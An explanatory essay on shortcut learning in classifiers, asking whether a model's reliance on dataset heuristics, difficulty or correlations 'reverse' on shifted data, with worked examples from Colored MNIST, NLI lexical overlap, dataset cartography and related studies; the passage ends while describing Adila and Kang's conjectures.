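# Whether a model's reliance on dataset heuristics can reverse on shifted data, and what this means for trusting in-distribution accuracy

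## What is a dataset heuristic, and in what senses can it reverse?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as an image or a pair of sentences, one of a fixed set of labels. In machine learning, a training procedure produces the classifier by adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples, the training set. To test whether the model has learned anything that carries over to new examples, researchers usually hold out a random part of their data before training. The model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of these held-out examples it labels correctly. The held-out examples are new to the model but come from the same source as the training data. Test data for the same task are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source or if researchers built them in a different way.

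Several different rules can produce the same high in-distribution accuracy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were at the top left or bottom right. A model could therefore classify the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or location. Held-out pictures from the same source share these patterns, so testing on them cannot distinguish the three rules. When the researchers broke the link between location and label, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

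In that dataset, location provides a heuristic (also called a shortcut), which is a rule that uses a surface feature to predict the labels in a dataset but is not valid for the task. Whether a rule is valid depends on what people want from the model, so it cannot be determined from the data alone.

A less artificial example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes the lexical overlap heuristic, the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", because the words are the same, but that answer is wrong because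 the judge paid the actor.

Both pairs have the heuristic's feature, but the heuristic gives the right label for the first, a supporting example, and the wrong label for the second, a contradicting example. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 supporting and 261 contradicting examples in the training set of MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset that crowd workers helped to write. The heuristic is therefore right on about 89% of the examples to which it applies. A model that adopts it loses little accuracy in training, and about as little on held-out data with the same mix of examples.

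A 2021 study of natural language inference (NLI) reported that the kinds of examples such a heuristic made easy in training were hard on data from another source, and the kinds it made hard were easy. "Reversal" can describe a change in the data, in the model's successes and failures, or in the model's own behaviour. Whether the finding should worry anyone who trusts in-distribution accuracy depends on which of these reversed.

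### Three kinds of reversal

A correlation reversal is a fact about two datasets and involves no model at all. The feature goes with one label in training and with the opposite label in the test data. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, write this down for images with a background $S$ and a class $C$. For each class $c_i$ and the background $s_i$ that accompanies it in training,

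$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S=s_i],\,\mathbb{1}[C=c_i]\big)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S=s_i],\,\mathbb{1}[C=c_i]\big)<0,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They imagine two groups of animal species that someone photographs in summer, one group in eastern Russia and one in the west. In winter the groups migrate and exchange places, and the landscape now points to the wrong animals. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, define a broader category, correlation shift, in which the feature becomes more or less common within a label while the labels keep their meaning and their overall frequencies. A correlation reversal is a shift large enough to change the sign.

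In a difficulty reversal, the group of examples that a model found easy in training is hard in the test data, and the group it found hard is easy. Researchers can measure difficulty by the error rate or by something finer, such as the probability the model gives to an example's true label in each epoch (one pass through the training set). An example is hard to learn if this probability stays low throughout training.

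A reliance reversal happens in the model's own behaviour. Reliance is how much the output changes because the feature is present, with all else held fixed. Take two versions of one example, $x^{+}$ with the feature and $x^{-}$ without it, and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the label the heuristic favours:

$$r(x) = p(\text{label}\mid x^{+}) - p(\text{label}\mid x^{-}).$$

This may mean recolouring an image, or replacing "paid" with "compensated" in the hypothesis of a sentence pair, which lowers the word overlap without changing the correct answer. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) use a related quantity in training. They add noise to the model's internal representation, mostly along the dimensions that correlate most strongly with the label, and penalise any resulting change in output.

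A trained model is a fixed function, so $r(x)$ for a given example cannot change. The average of $r$ can still differ between datasets because they contain different examples. The average would change sign only if the feature raised the label's probability in some contexts and lowered it in others, and the new data consisted largely of contexts where it lowered it. This is possible, but it is a much more specific claim than saying the model did badly on the new data.

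### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a small dataset in which one can work all of this out with arithmetic. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey, and made three versions of it, or environments, two for training and one for testing. Each image goes through the same steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the provisional label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
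2. The provisional label flips with probability 25%, which gives the final label.
3. The image gets a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, except that the colour flips with probability 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

Digit shape predicts the label 75% of the time in both training environments and at test. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. A model that used only colour would score 85% on the two training environments combined and 10% at test, while a model that used only shape would score 75% on both.

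A model could use both colour and shape, but this would make it no more accurate on new images from the training environments than using colour alone. The two flips are independent, so colour is right and shape wrong in $0.85 \times 0.25 = 21.25\%$ of the pooled training images, while shape is right and colour wrong in $0.15 \times 0.75 = 11.25\%$. Colour is therefore more likely to be right when the two disagree, and the most accurate rule is to follow it every time. Shape can only change how confident the model is in that answer.

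Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled examples, produces a model that comes close to following that rule. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. (The excess over 85% is probably memorisation of individual training images.) The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. Li and colleagues found that ordinary training scored 10.0% at test, and that none of 14 methods, most of them designed for shifted data, scored above 10.5%. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, also found 10.0% for ordinary training.

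How far below 50% the score falls depends partly on how researchers choose among the many models that a round of training produces. Salaudeen and Koyejo got 26.5% from ordinary training when they chose using held-out data from the test environment. The usual practice is to choose by ID accuracy, which here favours the models that depend most on colour. Li and colleagues kept ordinary training and changed only the validation data used to choose a model, pairing each image with one of similar colour and the opposite label. Test accuracy rose from 10.0% to 30.7%, because training had already produced some models that depended less on colour, and choosing by ID accuracy had missed them.

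The strength of the colour cue matters in the way the arithmetic predicts. Pal and colleagues varied how often colour agreed with the label in the training images, then tested on data where that link was reversed. Digit shape stayed 75% reliable, except that when colour always agreed with the label, colour alone was enough to predict it.

| Colour agrees with label in training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
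|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

When colour is less reliable than shape, the model relies mostly on shape, and its accuracy drops modestly on shifted images. When colour is the better predictor, in-distribution accuracy rises but accuracy on shifted images falls sharply. The model with the highest in-distribution accuracy in the table misclassifies every shifted image.

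Li and colleagues also rotated the environments, so that in some runs the training data included the one where colour and label agree only 10% of the time. Combining it with the 80% environment lowers overall agreement to 45%, which makes colour nearly useless. Ordinary training then scored 71.7% on the remaining environment, close to the highest accuracy possible from shape alone.

### What a score below chance means

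With two equally common labels, a model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50% at test, and one that ignored colour would score 75%. A score of 10% means that the model's answers still carry a great deal of information about the label, because inverting every answer would give 90% accuracy.

So the correlation reversed completely, but the model's reliance on colour stayed the same. Red raises the model's predicted probability of label 1 both in training and at test, which helps accuracy in training and hurts it at test. If the reliance had reversed too, the model would have scored about 90% at test. Because the digits in Colored MNIST have the same distribution in every environment, the average change in the model's output between the red and green versions of each digit is also the same in training and at test, apart from sampling noise.

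Nor is there a difficulty reversal. Call an image supporting if its colour matches its label in the way that was common in training, and contradicting if it does not. A colour rule gets every supporting image right and every contradicting image wrong, in any environment. With $s$ for the share of supporting images, overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = s \cdot a_{\text{sup}} + (1-s)\cdot a_{\text{con}},$$

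where $a_{\text{sup}}$ and $a_{\text{con}}$ are the accuracies within the two groups. For the colour rule these are 1 and 0, so accuracy is simply $s$, which is 85% in training and 10% at test. The same holds for probabilities. If a model that reads only colour gives the label matching the colour a probability of 0.85, then the true label gets 0.85 on every supporting image and 0.15 on every contradicting one, whatever the mix.

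Models that also use shape behave the same way. Suppose a model uses shape in one out of nine of the images where colour and shape disagree, and colour in all other images. Its test accuracy would be 17%, about what Arjovsky and colleagues measured.

| Rule | Supporting | Contradicting | Training mix (85% supporting) | Test mix (10% supporting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 0% | 85% | 10% |
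| Colour, with shape in one conflict in nine | 97% | 8% | 84% | 17% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The values in the columns for the two groups do not depend on the environment, because each group contains the same kind of images in training and at test. Only the proportions of the groups differ. A correlation reversal alone therefore cannot change how hard either group is for the model. It can only increase the share of examples of the kind the model was already getting wrong.

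Renaming the groups can create an apparent swap. If "the minority group" means whichever colour pairing is rarer in each dataset, the minority is hard in training and easy at test, but only because the term refers to different images in each. The comparison makes sense only if "supporting" and "contradicting" are defined the same way in both datasets.

A real difficulty reversal therefore needs another cause. The examples within a group might differ between the two sources in some way besides the heuristic's feature, or the researchers might be comparing two separately trained models. Differences between examples can easily arise in NLI. Of the 261 contradicting examples that McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second heuristic, that such a negation means contradiction,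 while still using word overlap elsewhere. Contradicting examples from another source may lack the negation, which would make them harder for the same model even if the balance of supporting and contradicting examples were the same in both sources.

### Other experiments that break or flip a correlation

Colored MNIST is a toy dataset with an unusually clean colour cue. Results on photographs and drawings are more varied. Salaudeen and Koyejo built one environment from cartoons of urban subjects (dogs, guitars, houses, people) and paintings of non-urban ones (elephants, giraffes, horses), and a second with the styles swapped. Models trained in the ordinary way on one of these environments plus ordinary photographs scored 31% or 43% on the other, depending on which was held out. Li and colleagues used photographs of celebrities in which wearing a hat was correlated with having or lacking a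 beard. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy at recognising beards fell to 16.8%.

A correlation reversal does not always push accuracy below chance. The *Spawrious* images show four breeds of dog against backgrounds that go with particular breeds in training and with others at test. A model that used only the background would get every test image wrong. After ordinary training, the smaller of the networks that Lynch and colleagues tested scored between 47% and 73% across six versions of the task, where guessing gives 25%. It evidently used the dogs as well as the backgrounds. A model can therefore score above chance on reversed data and still rely a good deal on the heuristic. A below-chance score is stronger evidence of that reliance.

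Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay in intensive care whether the patient would die in hospital. They added an artificial feature to the records, a copy of the true answer that they flipped about 10% of the time in the training regions and 90% of the time in the test region. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived. Ordinary training reached 0.879 without the added feature and 0.305 with it, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. The score recovered to 0.694 when the copy was wrong about 30% of the time in training, and to 0.865 when it was wrong half the time.

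They also trained a model on records from the test region, where the planted feature usually gives the wrong answer. It scored 0.963, because a feature that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. The two models rely on the same feature in opposite directions because its correlation with the label had opposite signs in their training data. Neither model changed how it responded to the feature when tested on new patients.

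In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) broke the correlation but did not reverse it. They mixed target sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, and gave each model five labelled recordings per class. In the matched tests, the new recordings had the same backgrounds as the labelled ones. In the shifted tests, the backgrounds overlapped between classes and no longer identified them. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.4% for one method on a small network, and from 95.3% to 87.0% for a simple classifier on top of CLAP, a large pretrained audio model. With one labelled recording per class, the losses were mostly smaller, and three methods on the small network did no worse on the shifted tests than on the matched ones.

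Lower accuracy on mixed recordings might only mean that the target sound is harder to detect in the new mixtures. Abu Ayoub and colleagues therefore also tested recordings with the background removed. Accuracy was higher than with mismatched backgrounds but still lower than with matching ones, even though the target sound was now alone on the recording. The matching backgrounds had been helping the models reach the right answer. This is reliance in the sense defined above, although no correlation had reversed.

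## What makes a heuristic easy or hard to learn?

Whether difficulty has reversed depends on how researchers measure it. Accuracy at the end of training shows only whether the model got each example right. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a finer measure that follows each example through training, and the 2021 NLI study also applied it to OOD data.

### Dataset cartography

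The method needs one ordinary training run. After each epoch, researchers record the probability that the model gives to the true label of every training example. If $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_E$ are the probabilities for one example over $E$ epochs, their mean is the model's confidence:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_E}{E}.$$

The standard deviation of the same probabilities is the variability:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(p_1-\bar{p})^2+(p_2-\bar{p})^2+\cdots+(p_E-\bar{p})^2}{E}}.$$

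Here are both measures for three examples over four epochs, with invented probabilities:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

For the hard example, the confidence is $(0.10+0.05+0.08+0.17)/4 = 0.10$ and the variability is $\sqrt{(0^2+0.05^2+0.02^2+0.07^2)/4}\approx 0.04$. The easy example has almost the same variability, because the model gets it right about as consistently as it gets the hard example wrong.

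Each example then becomes a point on a map, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Easy examples are at the top left, hard ones at the bottom left and ambiguous ones on the right. The regions have no fixed borders, so researchers usually rank the examples and select a group, such as the one-third with the lowest confidence.

Swayamdipta and colleagues drew such maps for four datasets, including SNLI, a predecessor of MNLI. They used RoBERTa-large, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and trained it further on each task. In every map, most examples were easy to learn. On the one dataset where they checked, the measures were fairly stable across training runs with different random seeds, with correlations of at least 0.75. The same example could still fall in a different region for a different kind of model, so "hard" always means hard for a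 particular model trained on particular data.

### From a hard example to a heuristic

Both formulas measure the difficulty of individual examples, and neither refers to a heuristic. Whether the model has learned a particular rule must be inferred from which examples are easy and which are hard. If the examples that contradict a heuristic are mostly hard and those that support it are mostly easy, reliance on the heuristic would explain this pattern, but the contradicting examples might be hard for some other reason.

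A common reason an example is hard to learn is that its label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset in which the model chooses which of two nouns completes a sentence, and trained again. The model's confidence in the labels of the flipped examples fell. A simple classifier could identify these examples from the confidence score alone, and it flagged about 15,000 of some 500,000 examples in the original SNLI training set. The researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, against 4% of the others. Even a model that had learned the task perfectly would give low probability to a wrong label, so low confidence on an example may reflect an annotator's mistake rather than the model's rule.

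Hard examples still contain more than their share of examples that contradict the heuristic. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background. They ranked the training images by how often the model learned an image and then got it wrong again. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is high when contradicting examples come near the top and roughly equals their share of the data when the order is random. The ranking scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random order. On another image dataset, MetaShift, it was barely informative, scoring 35.9% against 30.4%. Two other rankings, based on the model's error and on its uncertainty, did substantially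 better than chance on all five datasets in this comparison. Even on Waterbirds, where the heuristic is strong and known in advance, a list of hard examples includes a great many that don't contradict it.

### Word overlap and usable information

For the lexical overlap heuristic, a more direct approach is to group examples by how many words the two sentences share and compare the groups. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, did this for SNLI. Their measure is the amount of information about the label that a given type of model can extract from the input. It requires two trained models, $g'$, which sees the input $x$, and $g$, which sees only an empty text $\varnothing$ and so can learn only how common each label is. For an example with true label $y$, the pointwise usable information (PVI) is

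$$\text{PVI}(x\to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

With three equally common labels, the first term is 1.58 bits. If the model that sees the input gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is $1.58-0.15=1.43$ bits and the example is easy. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the PVI is $1.58-3.32=-1.74$ bits, which means the input lowered the probability given to the true label. The average PVI over held-out examples gives the usable information in the whole dataset.

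Using BERT, another pretrained language model, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the hardest SNLI examples were those where the premise implies the hypothesis but the two share no words. The easiest were contradictions with no shared words. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication would produce this pattern, because it would tend to misclassify the first kind of example and correctly reject implication in the second.

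The pattern may have another cause. Crowd workers can write an implied sentence by copying most of the premise, so implied sentences that share no words with it are unusual and may require more knowledge of word meanings. The researchers also counted shared words, whereas the heuristic applies only when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Averages by shared-word count therefore do not isolate the contradicting examples, which would best reveal the heuristic.

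Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained models on parts of the input. The full input gave 1.06 to 1.31 bits, depending on the label. The shared words alone gave 0.42 bits about implied pairs, 0.30 about contradictions and 0.18 about neutral pairs, while the hypothesis alone gave 0.55 to 0.59 bits for each label. So SNLI contains at least one cue that is more useful to BERT than word overlap, and an example may be easy for a model because of a heuristic the researchers were not studying.

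### Training on hard examples

If easy examples are the ones a heuristic can solve, then training mainly on hard ones should make a model rely on it less. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of several datasets. The table gives accuracy on OOD test sets. The test set for the two NLI datasets was a collection of examples covering various linguistic phenomena. The last column is for QNLI, a question-answering dataset, with a test set that other researchers had designed to fool models.

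| Training examples | SNLI | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.8% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 60.4% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| Hardest third | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Most ambiguous third | 63.5% | 66.9% | 83.9% |

Models trained on the hardest third of the data did as well as models trained on all of it, or slightly better, and models trained on the ambiguous third did best. The gains on the NLI tests are small, and these tests do not target the overlap heuristic. Easy examples were also necessary. On WinoGrande, models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data performed at chance, but replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough to make training work.

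HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built around lexical overlap and two related heuristics, is a more direct test. A model that always answers that the premise implies the hypothesis scores 50% on it. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) trained models on easy MNLI examples for two epochs and then on growing numbers of hard ones. With about 25% of the training data, RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS. After another 13% of the data, it had lost its good performance on HANS. They found no amount that worked for the smaller BERT-base, even though they had used BERT-base to choose the hard examples. They suggest that the right subset is hard to find reliably because MNLI contains little evidence against the heuristics.

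Models also lean towards one label, "implies", on the hard examples themselves. Bhargava and colleagues took hard examples that the model had already seen four times and scrambled characters in 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 percentage points on examples where the premise implies the hypothesis, and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. The scrambling reduced word overlap, so a model that only counted matching words should have moved the other way. They think the models had only a fragile grasp of what makes a pair contradictory, and went back to answering "implies" once the damage hid those cues.

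Dharmasiri and colleagues found that the effect of training on hard examples varied widely across ten datasets. They divided each dataset into groups by label and shortcut feature, trained models on the hardest 40% of examples, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Compared with training on a random 40%, worst-group accuracy rose on six datasets, stayed the same on one and fell on three. It rose from 58.2% to 74.6% on Waterbirds but fell from 60.5% to 46.0% on MNLI. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, training on the easiest 40% gave 79.0%, while training on the hardest 40% gave 38.3%.

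On Waterbirds and one other image dataset, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which ones they picked. Picking the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than picking at random, and sometimes worse. This is partly because the hardest examples include mislabelled and very odd ones, so a training set made from them contains more noise as well as more evidence against the heuristic.

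### Which of two predictive features does a network adopt?

In Colored MNIST, the network relied on colour because colour predicted the label more often than shape did. A feature's predictivity is the proportion of examples on which it gives the right label. Networks sometimes rely on the less predictive of two features, so predictivity can't be the whole explanation. Which feature a network relies on also depends on how easily it can extract the feature from the input, which researchers call extractability or availability.

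Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL). They labelled examples by whether the feature was present and trained a classifier on successively larger portions of them. Each time, they counted the bits needed to encode the labels of the next portion using the classifier's predictions:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{k}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in B_k} \log_2\frac{1}{q_k(y\mid x)},$$

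where $B_k$ is the $k$-th portion and $q_k$ is the classifier trained on all the portions before it (for the first portion, an even guess). If the classifier learns the feature quickly, it soon predicts the labels with high probability and the total is small.

The researchers first used sequences of ten numbers. The heuristic relied on whether a sequence contained a 2, but a different, valid feature determined the label. In the initial 200,000 training sequences, the two features always appeared together or not at all, so nothing in the data favoured the valid one. The researchers then replaced some sequences with ones that contradicted the heuristic by containing a 2 without the valid feature. In one test, the valid feature was the presence of a 1, which was as easy to extract as the presence of a 2. The network made no errors once 0.1% of the sequences contradicted the heuristic. In another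 test, the valid feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, and its MDL was about a thousand times higher than that of the heuristic's feature. The network then continued to follow the heuristic even when a large share of its training data contradicted it.

The same relationship appeared in pretrained language models that judged whether sentences were grammatical. In one of 20 versions of the task, the valid feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the heuristic's feature was that the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a contradicting example because "lawyer" is singular but the verb doesn't agree with its subject, "teachers". Lovering and colleagues measured the smallest share of contradicting examples at which a model reached a nearly perfect score. This share tended to be smaller when the valid feature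 was more extractable relative to the heuristic's, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the valid feature was the more extractable one, models used it even if the training data favored neither feature.

BERT and T5 could learn each valid feature when trained on it alone, so their failures came from competition with an easier feature. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), RoBERTa models learned from examples that fitted both a linguistic rule and a surface one. Pretraining could make the models favour the linguistic rule, but only with abundant data.

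Results for question answering are more complicated. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained models on questions that several heuristics could solve, then tested them on questions where only one still worked. When the task was to pick out a phrase from a passage, models relied most on the answer being in the first sentence, and less on matching the question's words or the type of answer it asked for. On multiple-choice questions, models relied more on word overlap with the passage early in training, but ended up relying more on particular words that tend to appear in correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these models may be able to detect matching words from the start, while learning which words are common in a dataset's correct options takes hundreds of training steps.

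They then varied the share of examples that contradicted each heuristic to see when models would score equally on supporting and contradicting examples. Scores became equal at 70% contradicting examples for answer position, 80% for the favoured words and 90% for word overlap. For the two less learnable heuristics in phrase-picking, scores stayed unequal at almost every mix. So the easier heuristics needed a smaller share of contradicting examples, which looks like the opposite of what Lovering and colleagues found.

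The two experiments used different criteria, however. Lovering and colleagues looked for nearly perfect performance, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on supporting and contradicting examples. Scores can stay unequal because the contradicting questions are harder for any model, for example when the passage words the answer differently from the question. They can also become equal because the model has begun to use the feature in reverse. If 70% of answers lie outside the first sentence, a model that can easily detect the first sentence can also easily learn to avoid it. Shinoda and colleagues did find that even larger shares of contradicting examples lowered the score on supporting ones. Their result is therefore weak evidence that easy heuristics are easier to remove.

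Lovering and colleagues point out that they had shown a correlation between extractability and use, and had not shown that one causes the other. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, came closer to showing this by setting the two properties separately. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right no more often, then made the shortcut's signal stronger in the input. Some use of the shortcut can be the best policy when the features are correlated, so they compared each network with the most accurate possible classifier:

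$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Reliance here means how closely the classifier's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the core feature. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias toward the stronger signal grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models.

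In a mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the strength of the feature's signal and $\mu$ is half the distance between the feature's average values for the two labels. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu\approx1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu\approx1.04$. The network would therefore be more sensitive to the weaker predictor if its signal were more than about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation depends on several approximations, so the exact threshold should not be expected to hold in larger networks.

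Hermann and colleagues also found the effect in images. A standard image network relied more on the larger of two coloured objects even when the smaller one was the better predictor. On Waterbirds, the background influenced the network more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds. A background fills most of a photograph, which may be why it often becomes a shortcut.

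### Shared rules and examples fitted one by one

A network that relies on a heuristic can still get nearly all the training examples that contradict the heuristic right by the end of training, so its final error on them no longer reveals the heuristic. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes that the network still uses a shared rule to classify the examples that support the heuristic but fits the contradicting ones individually, and that this makes its answers on the contradicting examples more fragile.

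To test this, Kumar blurred the Waterbirds training images and recorded which predictions changed. He then trained a new network, sampling equally within each class from the images whose predictions had changed and those whose predictions had not.

| Group | Training images | Flipped by blurring | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
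| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Contradicting images flipped about ten times as often as supporting ones. Giving the flipped images extra weight raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% Kumar reached by rebalancing with the true groups. Only 169 of the 462 flipped images were contradicting, but giving extra weight to some supporting images does little harm.

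The test is useful for detection, but it is weaker evidence that the network fits contradicting images one by one. Blurring removes fine detail and keeps broad areas of colour, so it damages the bird more than the background. A network that used both would then rely on the background, and its predictions would change on exactly the contradicting images, even if it had memorised none of them. Ordinary training also gave 57.3% and 77.8% accuracy on new contradicting images, where a network that used only the background would score close to zero, so the network had evidently learned something general about birds. The results come from a single training run on one dataset.

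### Does ease in training predict behaviour on other data?

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* by stacking two pictures in each image. The bottom picture was the core feature and the top one was the shortcut, and both always matched the label in training. They measured the difficulty of each kind of picture by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. They then blanked out the top picture and tested the network on the bottom one.

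| Bottom picture (depth) | Top picture (depth) | ID accuracy | Accuracy with top blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Vehicles (6.8) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 99.95% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Vehicles (6.8) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 50.5% |

The network did not use the shortcut when it was harder to learn than the core feature, even though the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. When the shortcut was easier, accuracy without it fell to chance. In another pair, the core feature was an easy digit and the shortcut was an even easier white patch. Accuracy without the patch fell to 69% on average and varied widely between runs. The ID scores in the table are all about 99% or higher, too similar to show which networks fail, and the networks that fail have slightly higher scores than those that do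 not.

How easy a heuristic is to learn relative to the valid feature therefore predicts whether the model will depend on it, and so whether accuracy will fall on data where the heuristic stops working. Further training does not necessarily remove the dependence. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that simpler shortcuts slow down the learning of core features, and that networks retain the shortcut even after they have fully learned the core feature.

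None of this predicts that the difficulty gap will reverse. The gap between examples that support the heuristic and those that contradict it may even widen on new data, because the model has trained for several epochs on the contradicting examples in its training set but not on the new ones.

The difficulty of an individual example transfers less well between datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the review "That was great!" could come from a set of restaurant reviews or film reviews, and that its PVI should differ between the two because models trained on them learn different things.

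## What did the study that reported a reversal find, and does it show one?

*Understanding Out-of-distribution* (Adila and Kang, 2021), a short NeurIPS workshop paper, reported the reversal. It compared the examples that were hard for an NLI model during training with the examples the model got wrong on data from another source, and concluded that the two groups are opposites in word overlap. The results suggest that difficulty at least partly reversed on one dataset. They do not show that the model's reliance on overlap reversed, and one of the reported correlations suggests that it did not.

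### The experiment

Adila and Kang used RoBERTa and three datasets. Besides MNLI, they used RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset with about 2,500 training pairs from news and Wikipedia, and WNLI, a set of about 850 sentence pairs that turn on ambiguous pronouns. They ran three comparisons:

| Training data | ID test data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI development set | WNLI training split |
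| MNLI | MNLI development set | RTE development set |
| RTE | RTE development set | WNLI training split |

None of the models trained on WNLI, so its training split could serve as test data.

Training lasted 8 epochs on MNLI and 50 on RTE, by which point the training error had settled at about 0.02. After every epoch, the researchers drew cartography maps of the training and test examples from the probabilities recorded so far, so the map for epoch 2 uses two probabilities per example and the map for epoch 8 uses eight. A test example is "hard to learn" if the model gives its true label a low probability after every epoch. The name is a little misleading, because the model never trains on test examples.

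Adila and Kang marked each example as supporting the lexical overlap heuristic, contradicting it, or neither. They also measured overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise:

$$o = \frac{|\text{premise words} \cap \text{hypothesis words}|}{|\text{hypothesis words}|}.$$

The heuristic applies when the overlap is 1.

They expected most OOD examples to stay in the hard region of the map while held-out MNLI examples moved to the easy region. They also expected the model to depend more on overlap for OOD examples, because those examples share fewer of the training data's deeper regularities.

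### Observations and conjectures

The paper labels its observations and conjectures separately, and the reversal is one of the conjectures.

On the map of the MNLI training data, examples that contradict the heuristic either stayed in the hard region between epochs 2 and 8 or moved towards the ambiguous region. On the test map, WNLI pairs that support the heuristic stayed in the hard region. From this, Adila and Kang conjecture that the kinds of examples that are hard and easy for a model in training "completely" flip on OOD data.

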